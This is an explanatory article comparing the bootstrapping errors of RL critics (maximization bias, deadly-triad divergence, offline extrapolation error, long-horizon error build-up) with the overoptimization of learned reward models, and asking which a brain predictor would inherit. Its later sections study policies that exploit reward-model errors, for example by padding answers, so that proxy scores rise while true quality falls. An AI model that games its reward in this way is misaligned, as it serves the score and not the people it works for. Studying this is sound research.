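# Bootstrapping errors in learned critics and overoptimization of learned reward models: which would brain predictors inherit?

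## What are a critic, a reward model and a brain predictor?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trying things out and receiving a numerical score, the reward. Designers often add a learned part that estimates how good a situation or an output is. This part is called a critic if it estimates how much reward is still to come, and a reward model if it replaces the reward itself in a task where nobody can write the reward as a formula. Both are approximations, and each has a characteristic way of going wrong.

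Some theories propose that the brain has similar parts, learned circuits that predict innate signals such as pain, pleasure or the command to salivate. If the brain has such predictors, they must make mistakes too, and those mistakes might resemble a critic's, a reward model's, both or neither. Which they resemble matters for understanding the brain and for building AI systems modelled on it.

### A robot and its charger

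In *Introduction*, the first chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) mention a mobile robot that must decide whether to collect more trash or return to its recharging station. In the simpler version used here, the robot is four moves from the charger. It earns 10 points when it docks and nothing for any other move.

Those points are the reward, which scores only the step just taken. The return is the total reward from a given moment onwards, usually with later rewards discounted. A reward that arrives one move later is multiplied by a fraction γ (gamma), one that arrives two moves later by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, the return is 10 from the square next to the charger, 9 from two moves away, 8.1 from three and about 7.3 from four. Without discounting, every route that ends at the charger would earn the same 10 points, however long it was.

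The policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation, here a direction for each square. A square's value is the return the robot can expect from there if it follows the policy, so the same square has a lower value under a policy that makes the robot wander. The critic, or value function, is a learned estimate of this value, written V(s) for a situation s. Some critics instead score an action in a situation, and in the brain theories the critic often scores a whole plan.

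People often confuse reward with value, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) puts this confusion first in a list of practical pitfalls. In the robot's room, reward is zero for every move except the last, so it gives the robot no reason to go left rather than right. Value rises with each square towards the charger, so the robot can find its way by moving to squares with higher values. Reward and value can even have opposite signs. If thick carpet covers the square two moves from the charger and stepping onto it earns a reward of −1, the square before it still has a value of −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1, and the robot should go ahead.

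Sutton and Barto compare reward to pleasure and pain, and value to a more farsighted judgment of how pleased we are with our situation. They say agents should choose actions by value, but values are much harder to determine than rewards, because the environment gives rewards directly while the agent must repeatedly estimate values from its own experience.

### The one-step target

The Monte Carlo method estimates values from completed runs. After the robot finishes the crossing, it adds up the discounted rewards and moves its estimate for each square it visited towards the total that followed. These targets are noisy, but they are real outcomes.

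Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait. After a single move from situation s to situation s′, with reward r, the learner forms the target

r + γV(s′)

and shifts its old estimate part of the way towards it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The step size α lies between 0 and 1, and the quantity in brackets is the TD error. In the target, the reward r comes from the world, while V(s′) is the critic's own current estimate of the next situation's value, which may be wrong. Training on one's own estimates in this way is called bootstrapping. Sutton and Barto (2018) justify it in *Temporal-Difference Learning*. If V(s′) were the true value of the next situation, the target would on average equal the true value of the current one. The learner doesn't have the true value of the next situation, so it uses its estimate instead.

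Suppose the robot starts with V = 0 everywhere and α = 0.5. On the first crossing, the early moves earn nothing and lead to squares with an estimate of zero, so no estimate changes until the last move. That move has a target of 10, since nothing follows docking, and the estimate for the nearest square rises to 5. On the second crossing, the robot steps from the square two moves out onto the nearest one. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the estimate for the farther square rises to 2.25. The robot earned no reward on that move, so the target came entirely from the critic's own estimate, and it is half the correct value of 9. Repeated crossings correct this error, because the robot receives real reward each time it docks and the updates pass that reward back to earlier squares.

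The textbook's example is a commuter who keeps revising a guess about the drive home. Leaving the highway 20 minutes into the trip, the driver expects 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later, stuck behind a truck, the driver expects another 10. The trip ends at minute 43. A Monte Carlo learner compares the guess of 15 with the 23 minutes that actually remained and finds an error of 8. A TD learner compares it with the 10 minutes spent since the highway plus the 10 still expected, and finds an error of 5. The two errors differ by 3 minutes because the guess made behind the truck was 3 minutes too low. The mistake in the later estimate has become part of the training target for the earlier one, and under some conditions such mistakes grow instead of shrinking.

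People use TD learning despite this mostly because it learns faster. Suppose that on another day the commuter guesses 30 minutes, but after 25 minutes is still in a traffic jam and expects 25 more. TD learning can move the original guess towards 50 immediately, while Monte Carlo learning has to wait until the commuter gets home. TD learning can also reuse old estimates. A commuter who changes offices but joins the highway at the same place already has good estimates for most of the trip, and can use them to estimate times for the new streets from the first day.

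### Learning a reward from comparisons

The robot's reward was easy to write down. But suppose its owner also wants it to cross the room considerately, without startling the cat or scraping the table legs. Writing a formula for that is close to hopeless, though the owner could watch two recordings and say which crossing was better. Chatbot developers have the same problem on a much larger scale, and they usually handle it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introduction to the method, that developers tune their models on preference data as a proxy because nobody can write a precise loss function for what people want from a model's outputs.

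To collect such data, developers show people a prompt x and two candidate answers and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, a network that turns a prompt and an answer y into a single number r(x, y). A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the numbers with the choices. In Lambert's *Lecture 8* it takes this form:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

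Here y_w is the answer the person preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any difference z into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about 73%, a lead of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the network to minimize the Bradley-Terry loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the choice the person really made:

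loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is about 0.13 for a pair that the network ranks correctly with a gap of 2, and about 2.13 if it ranks the same pair the wrong way round with the same gap. Training therefore mostly changes the network to correct the pairs it ranks wrongly.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves it unchanged. A reward model's score therefore has no natural zero, unlike the robot's points. A single scale also can't represent some preferences. The lecture's list of defects in preference data includes drift during and after labelling, dependence on framing, and intransitivity when the choices are complex. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can reproduce all three preferences. Training then produces compromise scores that don't show that the preferences conflicted.

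Like other supervised losses, the Bradley-Terry loss compares the network's outputs, here its scores, with a record that stays the same as the network changes. That record is what a person picked. A critic trained by TD learning has no such fixed record, because its targets change when its estimates do.

Once the reward model exists, developers optimize a policy against it. In RLHF the policy is the language model. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert calls the score a proxy reward, because at best it correlates with how good the chatbot is. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for straying from the policy they started with, and maximize

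average r(x, y) − β · KL(trained policy, starting policy)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each answer the trained policy writes, we calculate how many times more likely it is under the trained policy than under the starting policy, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero when the policies are identical, and large when the trained policy often writes things that the starting policy would hardly ever have written. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Raising it curbs overoptimization, in which answers get worse as their scores rise, though Lambert adds that training may then take more steps. The penalty keeps the policy closer to familiar answers, where the reward model's scores are more likely to be reliable, but it doesn't make the reward model itself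 more accurate.

A single system can contain both a critic and a reward model. For example, some RLHF algorithms train a critic to predict the score that the reward model will give. "Critic" and "reward model" are thus names for roles. Which role a network or a brain circuit has depends on where its training target comes from and what the rest of the system does with its output.

### Predictors in the brain

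Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into two systems. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, starts life with no useful content and has to learn it. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired. It runs innate reactions and sends the signals that train everything else. Byrnes's *New version of Intro to brain-like AGI safety* also places the centre of the brain's reward function in the Steering Subsystem. Under this function, pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. There is some evidence for the division. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes that a split between learning and steering explains why deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neuron types, although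 the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons. Byrnes also cites infant rats that appeared to suckle normally after surgeons removed the cortex, which he finds suggestive but not decisive. An otherwise sympathetic essay in Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details". The division may also be less sharp than the theory claims. One reader objected that the genome could preset some connections inside a learned circuit. Byrnes doubts that it does, but replied that little would change if it did, since the circuit would still need a learning algorithm and a signal to learn from.

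A brain predictor is a learned circuit that anticipates one of the innate signals. For example, food in the mouth innately makes an animal salivate. A learned circuit can receive the salivation signal along with other brain activity, such as the sight of a plate, the smell of the kitchen or the thought of lunch. Activity that tends to come just before salivation gains influence over the circuit's output, and in time the output arrives before the food. Innate circuits can act on this output, so the mouth waters before the first bite. Byrnes (revised 2026), in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 4 The short-term predictor*, describes the basic unit, which looks only a fraction of a second ahead, as supervised learning, because the signal that arrives afterwards shows what the output should have been. He suspects that the brain has hundreds or thousands of predictors that assess the animal's current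 thought in this way, and he calls them Thought Assessors. One of them predicts valence, roughly how good or bad the thought is all things considered, and this prediction can affect which plan the animal pursues.

Neither "critic" nor "reward model" fits such a circuit exactly, since a salivation predictor, for example, does not estimate reward of any kind. The critic is the closer match historically, because work on conditioning led to TD learning. According to The Transmitter's *What is intelligence*, Richard Sutton arrived at it by trying to turn mathematical models of Pavlovian conditioning, the learning that makes a dog salivate at a bell, into an algorithm. Byrnes also says that some of the brain's longer-range predictors amount to a critic. But the unit he builds them from learns from a signal outside itself, much as a reward model learns from a person's choices. Innate circuitry supplies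 that signal only part of the time, and the rest of the time the predictor receives its own output instead.

Whether a brain predictor is classified as a critic or a reward model matters because engineers correct errors in the two differently. For critics, they change how the training targets are computed, for instance by using a separate, slowly updated copy of the network. For reward models, they collect better labels, average over several models, or limit how far the policy may move. Someone who misclassified a brain predictor would look for the wrong errors and choose remedies that don't fix the real ones.

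## How do a critic's errors feed back into its own training?

The errors that bootstrapping passes from one estimate to another often do little harm, because discounting shrinks them and real rewards correct them, as they did for the robot and its charger. But the correction can fail when the critic picks the highest of many noisy estimates, when an update moves its own target, or when the target depends on actions missing from the data.

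### Picking the highest of several noisy estimates

For a critic that scores actions, Q(s, a) is the estimated return from taking action a in situation s and following the policy afterwards. In Q-learning, a common form of TD learning, the target for the action just taken is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over all actions available in the next situation. The agent means to take the best action there, so the maximum looks reasonable. However, it picks the action with the highest estimate, which may not be the action with the highest value.

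Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate contains noise drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54 because taking the maximum selects the action with the most positive noise. This maximization bias grows with the number of actions, from 0.56 for two to about 2.5 for a hundred. Best-of-n selection against a reward model starts with the same upward error, but the inflated score does not become a training target for the reward model.

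In a critic it does. Suppose every situation offers ten such actions, no move ever earns a reward, and fresh noise enters the estimates at every step. Let b be the average error that the estimates already have. The highest estimate then averages b + 1.54, and the target built from it is too high by γ(b + 1.54). With γ = 0.9, b rises from 0 to 1.39, then to 2.63 and 3.76, and it stops rising only where

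b = γ(b + 1.54)

The solution is b = 9 × 1.54, so the agent predicts a return of about 13.9 even though every reward is zero. With γ = 0.99, it would predict about 152.

Here the error that enters at each step is 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39, and bootstrapping multiplies it by ten. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* that, for a fixed policy, bootstrapping amplifies a one-step error by at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

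The ten-action case is close to the worst possible, since the actions are exactly tied and the noise never averages out. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calculates the bias for a less extreme case, where an owner decides each period whether to keep or replace an engine. At high mileage, replacing is worth 4.31 and keeping 4.08, a gap of 0.23. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the maximum is too high by only 0.00001, because such small noise almost never reverses the order of the two actions. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the bias is 0.18, or 79% of the gap. Maximization bias is therefore mostly a problem where the noise is about as large as the differences between the options. If the bias raises every estimate by the same amount, it doesn't affect the agent's choices, since the ranking stays the same.

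Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz identified the bias in 1993, and Hado van Hasselt proposed the standard remedy, double Q-learning, in 2010. The learner keeps two sets of estimates trained on different data, uses one set to pick the action, and takes that action's value from the other. In the ten-action example, the second set has independent noise, so its estimate for the chosen action averages 0 and the bias disappears. When the actions' true values differ, the target falls somewhat below the best action's value, because the first set sometimes picks an inferior action and the second set then gives that action's lower value.

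In 2016 van Hasselt and colleagues adapted the idea to deep networks as Double DQN. By Rawat's account, it cut overestimation by a factor of 3 to 5 on 49 Atari games and raised median performance by 20%. Double DQN takes its second set of estimates from an older copy of the same network, so the errors of the two sets are not fully independent. In tasks with continuous actions, such as setting the torque of a robot's joint, the two sets of estimates stayed so similar that much of the bias remained. Scott Fujimoto and colleagues responded in 2018 with clipped double Q-learning, which trains two networks and uses the lower of their estimates in the target.

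The lower of two noisy estimates is also biased, but downward. If the two estimates have independent standard normal errors and an agent picks an action without regard to them, the lower error averages −0.56. Bootstrapping accumulates this error as it did the positive one, and with γ = 0.9 the total settles at about −5.1. Underestimates are usually safer, because a policy favors actions with inflated values and avoids undervalued ones. But the agent then never learns that the actions it avoids were better than they seemed. Rawat cites Ciosek and colleagues (2019), who found clipped double Q-learning too pessimistic where uncertainty is high and proposed a more optimistic rule for exploration.

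### When an update moves its own target

Maximization bias comes from noise, and in the examples above it levels off. A critic can also diverge, with its estimates growing without limit, even without noise or maximization. This can happen because the estimates share the network's weights, so training on one situation changes the estimates for others, including the estimate used to compute the target.

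The simplest example comes from John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy (1997). *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses it to introduce its experiments. State A leads to state B, and every reward is zero, so both states are worth 0. The critic has a single weight, w, and estimates the value of A as w and the value of B as 2w, so the correct weight is 0.

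Suppose w = 1 and γ = 0.9, and the learner updates only A. The target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the current estimate is 1, so the update raises w. Raising w also raises the estimate for B, by twice as much, and the target moves further away. For any w the TD error is

γ · 2w − w = (2γ − 1)w

If γ is greater than 1/2, this error has the same sign as w, and each update pushes w further from zero. With a step size of 0.1 and γ = 0.9, every update multiplies w by 1.08. After a hundred updates, a weight that started at 1 has grown to about 2,200.

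Enough updates at B would prevent this. In the example B usually leads back to itself, so its estimate of 2w has a target of about 1.8w, and an update there multiplies w by about 0.96. An agent acting in this environment passes through A once and then stays in B for a while. If it makes one update at A and ten at B, w falls to 72% of its starting value. But w grows when the training data contain B too rarely. Even one update at B for each update at A is too few, since 1.08 × 0.96 is greater than 1.

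Divergence of this kind needs three ingredients, which Sutton and Barto named the deadly triad:

- Function approximation means that estimates for different situations share weights. If the critic kept A and B in separate rows of a table, training A would leave B alone, and A's estimate would settle at 0.9 times B's.
- Bootstrapping makes A's target depend on w. A Monte Carlo learner would instead train A towards the real return of 0, and w would shrink.
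- Off-policy data come from a different pattern of behaviour from the one the critic evaluates. Data from the policy itself would contain enough visits to B.

The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play many Atari games from the screen image, has all three ingredients and still works. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore measured how often such networks diverge in practice. They ran variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings for each game and three runs of each combination. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so every true value had to lie between −100 and 100. They called a run softly divergent if its estimates went outside that range.

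Plain Q-learning showed soft divergence in 61% of runs. Double Q-learning, which evaluates the chosen action with a frozen copy of the network, showed it in about 10%. A hybrid that reduces maximization bias but still takes its values from the network in training showed it in 33%. This intermediate rate suggests that both the maximization and the moving target contribute. No run diverged without limit, though estimates often rose past a million before falling back below 100. The two-state example behaves similarly if the critic gets one more adjustable parameter. Its values seem to diverge at first, then return to zero.

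Each ingredient mattered, though not always as the researchers had predicted:

| Change to plain Q-learning | Soft divergence before | Soft divergence after |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping after ten steps instead of one | 94% | 21% |
| Large network instead of small | 53% | 67% |
| Strong preference for replaying surprising moves | 52% | 77% |

Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to behave more like lookup tables and diverge less. Under plain Q-learning they diverged more often, though the best-performing runs also used larger networks. Runs with soft divergence generally played poorly, but some with value estimates around 1,000 played reasonably well, probably because the errors left the ranking of the actions intact. Each run lasted about 20 million frames, which was short by the standards of the time, so the percentages describe early training in networks of that generation,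 not a general rate for deep reinforcement learning.

The usual remedy is to compute the targets from the frozen copy, called a target network, and refresh it only occasionally, every 2,500 steps in these experiments. Between refreshes the targets stay fixed, like labels in supervised learning. In the two-state example, this only delays the growth of the weight. While the copy holds an old weight w₀, training moves w towards 1.8w₀. The next refresh copies the new weight, so the weight can still grow by up to 80% per refresh. Target networks also slow learning, because what the learner discovers about a reward cannot affect the targets for earlier situations until the copy is refreshed.

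Later work has explained more of this without settling it. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) asked when an update is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the largest difference between two sets of estimates. The two-state update instead expands differences, multiplying each by 1.08. They used their analysis to build an algorithm that learned simulated control tasks stably without target networks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects convergence proofs for methods with target networks and describes DQN as convergent. That seems too strong, because one of the proofs requires the learner to refit the whole critic in a batch at each round and another covers only linear critics. Rawat calls convergence in deep reinforcement learning an open problem, and Bista's list of practical pitfalls in the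 field includes assuming that guarantees for tables transfer to neural networks.

### Actions that the data never show

Offline (or batch) reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recordings. It is attractive where trial and error is slow or dangerous, but without trial and error the critic loses its main source of correction.

Suppose the robot's owner has a thousand recordings of the robot crossing the room, and in none of them does it drive under the sofa. For each recorded move, the critic's target is r + γQ(s′, a′). The reward r and the next situation s′ come from the recording, but the next action a′ comes from the new policy and may be to drive under the sofa. The critic has no data on what happens then, so the network extrapolates from other actions. The resulting error, called extrapolation error, may be large. Because the policy favors actions with high estimated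 values, it tends to select those the network has overestimated, and the target passes the overestimates back to the values of recorded moves.

An agent that still interacts with its environment can correct an overestimate by trying the action. If a robot overestimates the value of driving under the sofa, it drives there, gets stuck, and lowers its estimate. An offline agent learns only from fixed data, so it can't correct the error this way.

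Rawat's engine example shows exactly how such an error spreads. The policy keeps the engine at low mileage and replaces it at high mileage, and γ is 0.9. The data cover three of the four combinations of mileage and action, and leave out replacing at high mileage. Suppose the critic's estimate for that missing combination is 10 too high. If the owner keeps a high-mileage engine, it still has high mileage in the next period, when the policy replaces it. The estimate for keeping it is therefore too high by 0.9 × 10 = 9.00. A low-mileage engine has an even chance of reaching high mileage in the next period, so the error e for keeping it satisfies

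e = 0.9 × (½e + ½ × 10)

which gives e = 8.18. Replacing a low-mileage engine leads to another low-mileage engine, so that estimate is off by 0.9 × 8.18 = 7.36.

The Bellman residual is the difference between an estimate and its one-step target, and training a critic means making this difference small. Here the residual is already zero on all three combinations in the data, so more training on the same data would change nothing, yet all three estimates are wrong by between 7.36 and 9.00. A single wrong guess about an unrecorded action causes these errors. Maximization plays no part, because the policy is fixed.

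Rawat found the same in a larger simulation, in which an agent decides how much capital to carry into the next period. The data contained 2,000 moves but covered only 11 of the 4,795 possible combinations of situation and action. A method that minimizes the Bellman residual directly reached an average squared residual of 0.00014, while one that uses a target network reached 0.21, about 1,500 times as high. Their average value errors were 7.38 and 7.31, which were statistically indistinguishable. Comparing the two critics by training loss would therefore have wrongly suggested that one was much more accurate.

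With a policy that searches for high values, the damage is worse. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trained a standard algorithm called DDPG on recordings of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. DDPG trains a separate policy network to choose the actions that the critic values most. The researchers tried three sets of data, each from a million steps:

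- In one test, the agent learned from everything that another DDPG agent had experienced during its training, including many random variations. The values were unstable and performance suffered.
- In another, two agents trained side by side on identical data, but only one of them chose the actions. The passive agent did much worse in every trial. Its values diverged, while those of the active agent stayed stable.
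- In the last, the agent learned from an expert's recordings. It soon preferred actions the expert never took, its values diverged quickly, and it failed to learn the task.

The side-by-side test is the most informative because the two agents had the same algorithm and data. Only the active agent tried the actions it overvalued, and the results went into the data.

Fujimoto and colleagues designed Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) to prevent this problem. A generative model learns which actions the recordings contain in each situation and proposes several similar ones. Another network adjusts these proposals within a narrow range, so the critic has relevant data for all of them, and the critic picks the one it rates highest. The training target also gives more weight to the lower of two critics' estimates. The researchers proved that, in small deterministic environments, a table-based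 version starting from any recorded situation does at least as well as the policy that produced the data.

BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), which Aviral Kumar and colleagues published in 2019, relaxes this design. It trains its own policy network and only requires the network's actions to stay statistically close to those in the data, as measured by maximum mean discrepancy. It also penalizes actions on which several critics disagree. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) describes both methods and tests a version of BCQ and other algorithms on Atari games, but leaves out BEAR because it needs continuous actions. The algorithms learned from 10 million moves by one partly trained DQN agent. Many of them, including some designed for offline use, played worse than that agent. BCQ matched or beat the agent playing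 without its random exploratory moves.

That is a modest success, and the researchers say that merely matching the old policy is often unsatisfactory. Their version of BCQ has a threshold that sets how common an action must be in the data before the critic can use it. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, with all its extrapolation error, and a threshold of 1 gives pure imitation of the data. A designer has to choose a value in between, and higher values rule out more of the improvements that offline learning was meant to find.

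The need for such limits depends on the data. In 2019, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues found that standard algorithms could learn offline from the whole training history of a DQN agent, about as well as an agent that learned by playing. That history covered 50 million steps by a long series of changing policies, so it contained many of the actions a new policy might try. Volume alone doesn't explain the result, since a million expert steps in Hopper were useless for DDPG.

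Another family of methods leaves the policy free and makes the critic pessimistic. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the values of actions outside the data and raises those of actions in the data, so that the policy has less reason to go looking for unfamiliar ones. A newer approach by Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, computes a cautious value from two critics:

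(average of the two estimates) − β × (half the gap between them)

With β = 1, which they used in all their tests, this is the lower of the two estimates, as in clipped double Q-learning. They use this cautious value to choose the next action in the target, searching near the current policy for an action where it is high. The method improved two existing offline algorithms on standard benchmarks.

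Pessimism has a drawback here too, because it can penalize an excellent action that is rare in the data. The critics have few examples of such an action and will probably disagree about its value, so the formula penalizes it just as it penalizes a bad action that happens to look good. Zhang and colleagues similarly object that methods that tie the policy tightly to the data can fail to find the best policy. Disagreement between critics also misses some errors, since two networks that learned from the same recordings can make the same mistake about an unrecorded action, in which case the formula subtracts nothing.

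### How errors add up over long tasks

A critic can be inaccurate on a long task even with good coverage. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, analyse a chain of H steps without discounting. The critic's error at each point is the error it makes in the step to the next point (the one-step residual) plus its error at that next point, so its error at the start is exactly the sum of the residuals along the chain.

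If those residuals are random and nearly independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error at the start is

√(H × TD loss)

where the TD loss is the average squared residual. Suppose the loss is 0.01, so a typical residual is 0.1. The error at the start is then about 1 in a task of 100 steps and about 10 in a task of 10,000 steps, although the loss is the same in both. If the residuals all have the same sign, as a persistent upward bias would make them, nothing cancels and the error reaches 10 after only 100 steps.

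Discounting limits the growth of errors because it gives little weight to those more than about 1/(1 − γ) steps away, but it also gives little weight to rewards that far away. With γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps ahead has less than 0.003% of its full weight, so an agent that discounts heavily enough to suppress its errors may not learn to pursue a distant goal.

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data would solve the problem. They recorded up to a billion moves for each of four hard simulated robot tasks, about a thousand times the usual amount. They checked that the recordings covered the needed behaviour, and dropped goals that would have required the agent to go beyond the data. None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely at moving eight cubes into place. Enlarging the networks to 591 million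 parameters did not fix this, and neither did nine other kinds of change, including different update rates for the target network and averages over several critics.

Agents can fail at such large tasks for many reasons, so Park and colleagues also built a simpler one. A combination lock has H states in a row, and in each state one of two actions is correct. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. They compared a critic that bootstraps after every step with one that adds up the real rewards over 64 steps before it bootstraps. In a lock with 4,096 states, information from the end has to pass through 4,096 bootstrapped targets for the one-step critic and 64 for the other. Both critics had the same correct values to learn. As the lock got longer, the one-step critic's performance fell faster, and its value errors were larger. This supports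 the view that the chain of targets is itself a cause of failure, separate from missing data.

Multi-step targets have their own cost, because they include whatever actions the recordings happen to contain. If the recorded agent made a mistake within the 64 steps, the target blames the earlier action for it. Xu and colleagues combine both effects in one formula for the squared error at the start:

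(H/n) × TD loss + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × A²

Here n is the number of steps before bootstrapping, and A is how much worse the recorded actions are, on average, than those of the policy the critic evaluates. In a task of 1,000 steps with a TD loss of 0.01 whatever the value of n, one-step targets give an error of about 3.2. Ten-step targets reduce the error to about 1.3 if A is 0.001, but raise it to about 9 if A is 0.01.

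No single n is therefore right for data of mixed quality. Xu and colleagues propose a method that extends a target through a recorded action only if the critic values that action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives. Otherwise it bootstraps immediately. On the combination lock, this method had the lowest value errors at every length they tried, and it did better than fixed-length methods on long robot tasks. Most of its targets were only one or a few steps long, so the gain came from choosing which targets to extend. That choice still relies on the critic's own ranking of actions, which extrapolation error can distort.

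Shortening the horizon can also discard information that more data can't restore. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a learner trained only on segments of a fixed length may be unable to tell the best policy from a worse one, even in a simple deterministic environment with unlimited data. If two policies look the same within every segment and differ only in where they eventually lead, the learner needs an estimate of what comes after the segment, which usually comes from bootstrapping.

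## What happens when a policy is optimized against a reward model?

A reward model's training labels stay the same when its scores change, so its errors can't feed back into its own training as a critic's can. Its errors do harm when developers train a policy to write whatever the model scores highly, because the policy eventually writes answers unlike any that people compared.

### Accurate on the data, wrong beyond them

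Suppose the true quality of an answer depends only on its length and equals 4x − x², where x is the length in hundreds of words. Quality rises up to 200 words, then falls as the answer fills with padding, and reaches 0 at 400 words. People compare answers of between 50 and 150 words, where longer is always better, and a simple reward model learns the score 2x from their comparisons. This score ranks every pair in the data correctly and exactly matches the difference in quality between the shortest and longest answers.

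A policy that starts with 100-word answers can raise its score by writing more. As its answers grow to 200, 300 and 400 words, the score climbs from 2 to 4, 6 and 8, while true quality rises from 3 to 4, then falls to 3 and finally to 0. Testing the reward model on the original data would not have revealed this overoptimization, because the reward model ranked all of those pairs correctly.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that unlimited data of the same kind would not remove the problem either. Training finds the reward model parameters with the lowest average loss on answers from the starting policy. After some updates the policy writes different answers, and other parameters would usually fit those better. The argument assumes that no setting of the network reproduces human preferences exactly,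 just as no straight line matches the curve above. It does not apply to a network flexible enough to match them everywhere, but with limited data such a network could still be wrong about unfamiliar answers.

### The gold-model experiment

To measure overoptimization, researchers need to know the true quality of a policy's answers at many points in training, which would take a huge number of human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold reward, shifted so that the starting policy averaged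 0.

They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The policy itself doesn't change, but the picked answers have a different distribution from ordinary ones, with a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. That is about 3.6 for n = 100 and 10 for n = 60,000. In reinforcement learning (RL), the scores change the policy itself. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

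best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization lowers it. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying many forms. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. The RL formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small d.

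Under these formulas, best-of-n reaches its highest gold reward, α²/4β, at d = α/2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak gain is 1.25 at a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of roughly 1,400 answers. Halving β would double the peak gain and quadruple the KL divergence at which it occurs. For RL, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero when d is e (about 2.7) times as large.

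Larger proxies had later and higher peaks. In RL, the researchers could keep α the same for every proxy size, and only β fell as the proxies grew, so a larger proxy mostly reduced the later damage. More data also helped, though less regularly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Using four times as much data clearly helped, but going through the same data four times instead of once changed nothing.

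A larger policy gained less from optimization because it started from better answers. It did not exploit the proxy's errors much sooner, since a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. The researchers tried only these two sizes.

Adding a KL penalty let RL reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but it didn't improve the gold reward at that divergence. The penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, as ending the training early would have done. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods, because RL moves much further from the initial policy in KL than best-of-n does for the same improvement. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy score instead, the two methods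 looked much more alike, and RL reached a higher peak gold reward.

### Why noise alone does not make quality fall

Ordinary noise in the scores doesn't cause a decline, so the decline needs another explanation. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an error, with the two drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so the highest-scoring of 100 answers has an expected score of 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55.

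True quality and error have the same variance, so on average each contributes half of this score, or about 1.77. The score is inflated because the answer was chosen for having the highest score, and a critic's maximization bias has the same cause. The chosen answer is still much better than a random one, whose quality averages 0. With 10,000 answers, the expected score is about 5.45 and the expected quality is about 2.72, so choosing from more answers still improves quality.

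If the errors vary more, quality rises more slowly. In general, its share of the score's rise is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

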